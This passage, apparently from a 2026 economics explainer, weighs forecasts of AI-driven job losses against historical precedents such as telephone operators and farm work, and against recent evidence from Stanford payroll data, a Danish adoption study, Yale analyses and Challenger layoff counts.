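In Anthropic's extreme scenario, cognitive jobs would disappear at about the same yearly rate as telephone operators' jobs did. But cognitive occupations employ 62 percent of the workforce, while operators were a tiny part of it. As a share of all jobs, the yearly loss would be more than nine times as large as the loss of farm work.

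Goldman Sachs's forecast is about twice the farm figure, but this overstates the gap. The bank counts everyone AI displaces in any occupation, while the farm figure is the net loss in one sector at a time when other occupations were also shrinking. The forecast is therefore within the range of past job losses, though towards the upper end, as is Anthropic's substantial scenario. Acemoglu's estimate is well within that range, because even if AI took over all the tasks he expects it to affect, the loss would be about 0.5 percent of work a year.

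No earlier technology removed jobs as fast as in the other four. The United States has lost jobs as fast as in Anthropic's extreme scenario, but only in slumps, and total employment later recovered. Anthropic says its fastest scenarios involve growth "faster than anything in economic history".

Retirement would also absorb much less of a loss that fast. About 9 percent of workers retire in three and a half years, so even if no school-leaver or graduate started a cognitive job before 2030, more than half of the 21.5 percent fall would have to come from people leaving in mid-career. Goldman Sachs's 9 percent job loss is much smaller than the quarter of workers who would retire in ten years, so employers could in principle make all those cuts without dismissing anyone, but fewer young people would find a first job.

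In the forecasts, jobs also start to decline much sooner after the invention. The number of handloom weavers began to fall more than 40 years after the power loom was invented, and the number of telephone operators about 60 years after automatic switching was invented. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, cognitive employment starts to fall within about four years of ChatGPT's release.

### Whether AI is different

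Amodei expects AI to break the historical pattern mainly because it could disrupt many kinds of office work at once. The dial telephone replaced operators but not typists or waitresses, so young women could take those jobs instead. The closest historical parallel is the cities that the Depression hit hardest, where other employers were not hiring and young women's employment fell. Office workers could still move into physical or face-to-face jobs, and farm families made an even bigger move when they went to factories and offices. But much of that move took place between generations, as children took up different work from their parents, and that kind of change would not help a 50-year-old accountant who lost her job.

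AI is also easier to distribute. AT&T had to install equipment in every exchange and a new telephone in every home, whereas an AI company can offer a new model to millions of users in a day. But AT&T's main difficulty was reorganising the business around the machines, and companies that adopt AI have to reorganise too. The history of the telephone is therefore a good reason to doubt that adoption will be immediate, but a weaker reason to expect another 60-year wait, because AI can do some of the reorganising itself.

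Amodei's point that AI could also do the new jobs is the strongest argument that its effect on jobs will differ from that of earlier technologies. Former spinners had several decades of work at the handloom before the power loom ended it, and typing remained a common job for decades after the first dial exchanges. If Amodei is right, AI could take over the new jobs almost immediately.

Feigenbaum and Gross reply that people in the 1920s and 1930s also feared that the lost opportunities would never return, and were wrong. They add that the basic forces, including the creation of new tasks, should work the same way in any period. This is a good response to the claim that automation always causes lasting unemployment, but a weaker one to the argument about AI, because a telephone exchange could only connect calls and employers still needed people for every new task.

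## What employment data show by late 2026

Four years after ChatGPT's release, US unemployment is still low. It was 4 percent in November 2026, or 6.9 million people, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which republishes the official figures. The share of adults with a job was 59.3 percent, almost the same as in March, so people giving up the search for work can't explain the low rate since then.

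Hiring is weak, however. Employers added an average of 71,000 jobs a month in 2026, which Xinhua calls lacklustre compared with earlier years. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) cites high interest rates and inflation as the likely causes.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York put the unemployment rate for recent graduates aged 22 to 27 at between 5 and 6 percent in late 2025, about a percentage point or more above the rate for all workers. Recent graduates used to have lower unemployment than the workforce as a whole, but they lost that advantage before ChatGPT came out, so AI can't be the only cause.

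### Young workers in the Stanford payroll data

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that AI is already reducing employment for some workers. The three Stanford researchers used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. Their sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees.

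Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks GPT-4 could do or speed up. They then compared how employment had changed in each group since November 2022, separately for each age range. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, employment in them would be 110 percent of its 2022 level instead of 89 percent:

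**0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81, a shortfall of 19 percent**

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4 percent, compared with 6 percent for the whole sample.

The first version of the study, from August 2025, reported a relative fall of 13 percent, which many people still quote. The change from 13 to 19 percent exaggerates how much the gap has widened, because the two figures use different methods. The 13 percent came from a statistical model that adjusted for events at each firm, such as a bad year for sales. The 19 percent is a simple comparison, which would have given 15 percent in July 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the adjusted estimates changed more than the raw ones when they improved their data, so the 13 percent figure was less reliable than it seemed.

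The gap comes from employers hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs. After 2022, young workers in those jobs became less likely to leave or lose them, as did other young workers. Base pay followed much the same trend in more and less exposed jobs. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks for them, and held steady or grew where they use it more to assist their own work.

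As a rough upper limit, a gap of 21 percentage points would mean a shortfall of just under 2 million jobs in three and a half years. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, which would be at most 16 million people nationally, and about 57 percent of them, or 9 million, were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. The true number is probably much lower, because the sample has a larger share of exposed jobs than the country does, and some young people who missed out on an office job took a less exposed one instead. Total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 2 percent.

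### Interest rates, over-hiring, tax and education

Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and expensive borrowing discourages firms from hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, which can differ from its exposure to AI. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to interest rates but has little exposure to AI. The adjustment made almost no difference, and young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still fell by 18 percent relative to the least exposed fifth. The test is imperfect because its measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods.

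Technology companies also hired too many people during the pandemic and later cut back. A tax change made programmers more expensive from 2022, because companies could no longer deduct the full cost of research, including software development, in the year they spent the money. Either could explain a slump in junior programming jobs. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out all computer occupations, the gap hardly changed, and when they left out technology firms, it shrank only slightly.

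Education is a stronger alternative explanation. Exposed jobs tend to require a degree, so anything that hurts young graduates will look like an effect of AI. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the gap, from 18 to 9 percent. In a second sample of firms it falls to 6 percent, which could be due to chance. The payroll records can't show why this adjustment shrinks the gap. The pandemic may have damaged students' education, or employers may have wanted fewer graduates for some reason other than AI. Alternatively, AI may be best at the kind of knowledge universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect.

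Exposed jobs had also boomed during the pandemic. By mid-2020, young workers' employment in these jobs had risen about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed jobs, and it has since fallen 30 points on the same measure. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the boom by November 2022, so a return to normal can't explain the other 17.

The gap is also much smaller in a national survey, the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 2 points there, and possibly zero, compared with 13 in the ADP data. The gaps are similar in professional, information and financial services, at 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey. They differ most in education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it estimates immigration. So the 19 percent figure probably overstates the national gap, but young people do seem to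 be losing ground in office industries.

In *No Widespread Displacement*, a summary of the revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write that they can't yet say definitively whether AI is the cause.

### Danish firms that adopted AI

ADP's data don't identify firms, so the Stanford group couldn't check whether the firms that hired fewer young people were the ones using AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) could make that check for Denmark in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, covering 11 highly exposed occupations such as software developers, accountants and customer support staff, and linked the answers to official records of pay, hours and employment.

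Humlum and Vestergaard compared how employment changed after ChatGPT's release at workplaces that did and didn't encourage chatbot use. If both groups had cut junior staff by, say, 5 percent, the estimated effect of adoption would be zero, because something other than the employer's own use of AI must have caused the cuts.

The researchers found that employment of young workers in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but employers that encouraged chatbot use did not account for the decline. Workers who used chatbots earned and worked about as much as similar workers who didn't, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 percent after two years. Most users (85 percent) spent the time they saved on other tasks. Where employers promoted chatbots, about 17 percent of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking the AI's output.

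This is good evidence that early chatbots did not cause the fall in junior jobs. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of AI in late 2026, because the employment records end in December 2024, before agents could do long tasks on their own. Comparing adopters with non-adopters could also miss job losses that affect both. For example, an advertising agency may hire fewer junior writers because its clients now use AI, whether or not the agency does.

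Some American evidence points the other way. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment in the most exposed jobs fell most, by about 19 percent, in the states where Claude use was highest. But those states may differ in other ways that affect employment, such as how much their economies depend on technology companies.

### The whole workforce

The Budget Lab at Yale University looks for signs of AI in the American workforce as a whole. It measures how quickly the mix of occupations is changing and compares this with the arrival of computers and the internet. Its first edition, in October 2025, found no "discernible disruption" 33 months after ChatGPT's release, as TechRepublic's *Study* reports. The share of workers in highly exposed jobs had stayed steady, and exposed workers were not a growing share of the unemployed, according to NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse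 arrived?*

Later editions have reached much the same conclusion. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reports that the mix of jobs has changed slightly faster than it did when earlier technologies were first introduced, but that there is no link between AI use and employment or unemployment. The October 2026 edition still found no clear signal.

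The Yale and Stanford findings are compatible. Young workers in exposed occupations hold at most about 6 percent of jobs, so losing a fifth of those jobs would change the overall mix by only about one percentage point.

In *Labor market impacts of AI* (March 2026), Anthropic researchers Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory offered a possible reason for the small effects, which is that people use AI for far fewer tasks than it could help with. Their measure combines what language models could do with what people use Claude for at work. In computer and mathematical occupations, AI could do or speed up 94 percent of tasks, but observed use covered only 33 percent. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers. In July 2026 McCrory again concluded that AI had had no significant effect on the US labour market.

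If employers cut jobs only once AI is doing the work, this wide gap explains why employment has changed so little. The 33 percent figure is probably too low because it leaves out people's use of other companies' models. But a task can count as covered even if AI does only part of it, or does it only in some places.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers blamed AI for 54,836 cuts in 2025, less than 5 percent of the total, according to the firm's *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026).

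Employers blamed AI for 142,393 announced job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, as CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) reports from Challenger's latest release. That was 21 percent of all announced cuts. The share rose partly because total cuts fell by 41 percent, to 692,510. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, shows that this fall was largely due to far fewer government cuts. But the number of cuts blamed on AI also more than doubled.

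The monthly figures are erratic. November's 20,992 cuts were more than 16 times October's number. Insurers and makers of consumer products, as well as technology companies, blamed AI for cuts that month, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

The count can overstate AI's effect because nobody checks the reasons employers give. A company that hired too many people, or whose sales are falling, may prefer to tell investors that it is becoming more efficient. Layoffs often have several causes. Challenger's report, quoted in Fortune (2026), attributes technology layoffs to AI "coupled with over-hiring over the last decade". Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Challenger and the labour-data company Lightcast want employers to name the work that AI changes. Announcements can also come years before the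 cuts. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030.

The count can also understate the effect because it omits unannounced layoffs and vacancies that employers never fill. The Stanford data suggest the losses are in those unfilled vacancies. Some employers give another reason for cuts even when AI plays a part. In 2025, employers attributed 133,611 cuts to "restructuring", which could include reorganising work around AI.

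Even if AI caused every job cut attributed to it, 142,393 cuts in 11 months works out to about 155,000 a year, or 0.7 percent of the 21.2 million layoffs and discharges in 2025.

### How large a loss would show up

AI could be displacing many more people than that without any clear sign in the unemployment rate. The number it adds to unemployment depends on how long displaced workers search:

**people displaced per year × months of searching ÷ 12 = extra people unemployed**

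The unemployment rate fell from 4.3 percent in March 2026 to 4 percent in November, so ordinary fluctuations could easily hide a rise of 0.3 points. In a labour force of about 172 million, that is roughly 500,000 people. If displaced workers each need three months to find work, as in normal times, AI would have to displace about 2 million people a year to add that many to the unemployed. If they each need eight months, about 800,000 a year would be enough.

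Monthly payroll figures are no better for this purpose. In its early December jobs report, the government cut its estimate of September's job growth from 60,000 to 3,000. That revision is more than three times the 16,000 jobs a month that Goldman Sachs thought AI was removing from the economy in April.

The two detailed studies can detect somewhat smaller losses, provided that these fall on the workers they examine.

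| Evidence | What it could just detect | Equivalent loss in US jobs per year |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, three-month search | A rise of 0.3 points | 2 million |
| Unemployment rate, eight-month search | A rise of 0.3 points | 800,000 |
| Stanford, workers over 25 | A 6% gap between the most and least exposed fifths after 43 months | 550,000 |
| Danish study | A 2% fall in users' hours after two years | 600,000 |

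The Stanford row is based on the study's margins of error and the assumption that the most exposed fifth of occupations has a fifth of American jobs, or 33 million. The Danish row applies the Danish study's precision to the roughly 60 million Americans who use generative AI for work. Both estimates are rough, but they show that AI could be eliminating several hundred thousand jobs a year without it showing in the evidence so far.

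### Which forecasts the record can test

The next table spreads each forecast evenly over its period and assumes that everyone displaced looks for another job.

| Forecast | Jobs lost per year | Rise in unemployment, three-month search | Rise in unemployment, eight-month search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, converted with Goldman Sachs's ratio | 0.1–0.2 million | under 0.1 points | under 0.1 points |
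| Forrester, AI's half of the losses | 1 million | 0.15 points | 0.4 points |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 million | 0.2 points | 0.6 points |
| Amodei, half of entry-level office jobs | 2–4 million | 0.3–0.6 points | 0.8–1.6 points |
| Boston Consulting Group | 3.2–5 million | 0.5–0.7 points | 1.2–1.9 points |
| Senate staff | 10 million | 1.5 points | 3.9 points |

The employment data count most heavily against the Senate staff's forecast, at least if the job losses were to come at an even pace. That pace would have meant ten million extra layoffs in the year after October 2025, raising the total by almost half, but layoffs stayed low. The forecast could still come true if most of the losses come later, though employers would now have to eliminate about 11 million jobs a year for nine years. An even pace also looks wrong for Boston Consulting Group's estimate, but the group said only that AI *could*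 eliminate that many jobs and was vague about when.

Amodei's unemployment forecast still has until May 2030 to come true. The Stanford study gives some support to his forecast for entry-level jobs, since young office workers are the group falling behind in employment. But their shortfall grew by four percentage points in about a year. At that rate it would reach roughly 35 percent by mid-2030, less than the half he forecast, even if AI caused all of it.

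The data can't yet show which of the estimates from Acemoglu, Forrester and Goldman Sachs is closest, even though the bank's figure is about ten times Acemoglu's, because all three are consistent with low unemployment and few layoffs. If employers are delaying job cuts until a recession, as the bank expects, the difference may not appear in the data until then. It is also too early to test Anthropic's scenarios or the economists' forecasts of labour force participation.

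Testing forecasts about robots requires different evidence, because the Stanford study uses the least exposed jobs, many of them physical, as its comparison group. If robots began to replace young warehouse workers, employment in that group would fall, and the gap between it and more exposed jobs would narrow. AI would then look less harmful to young office workers even though machines were replacing more workers overall.
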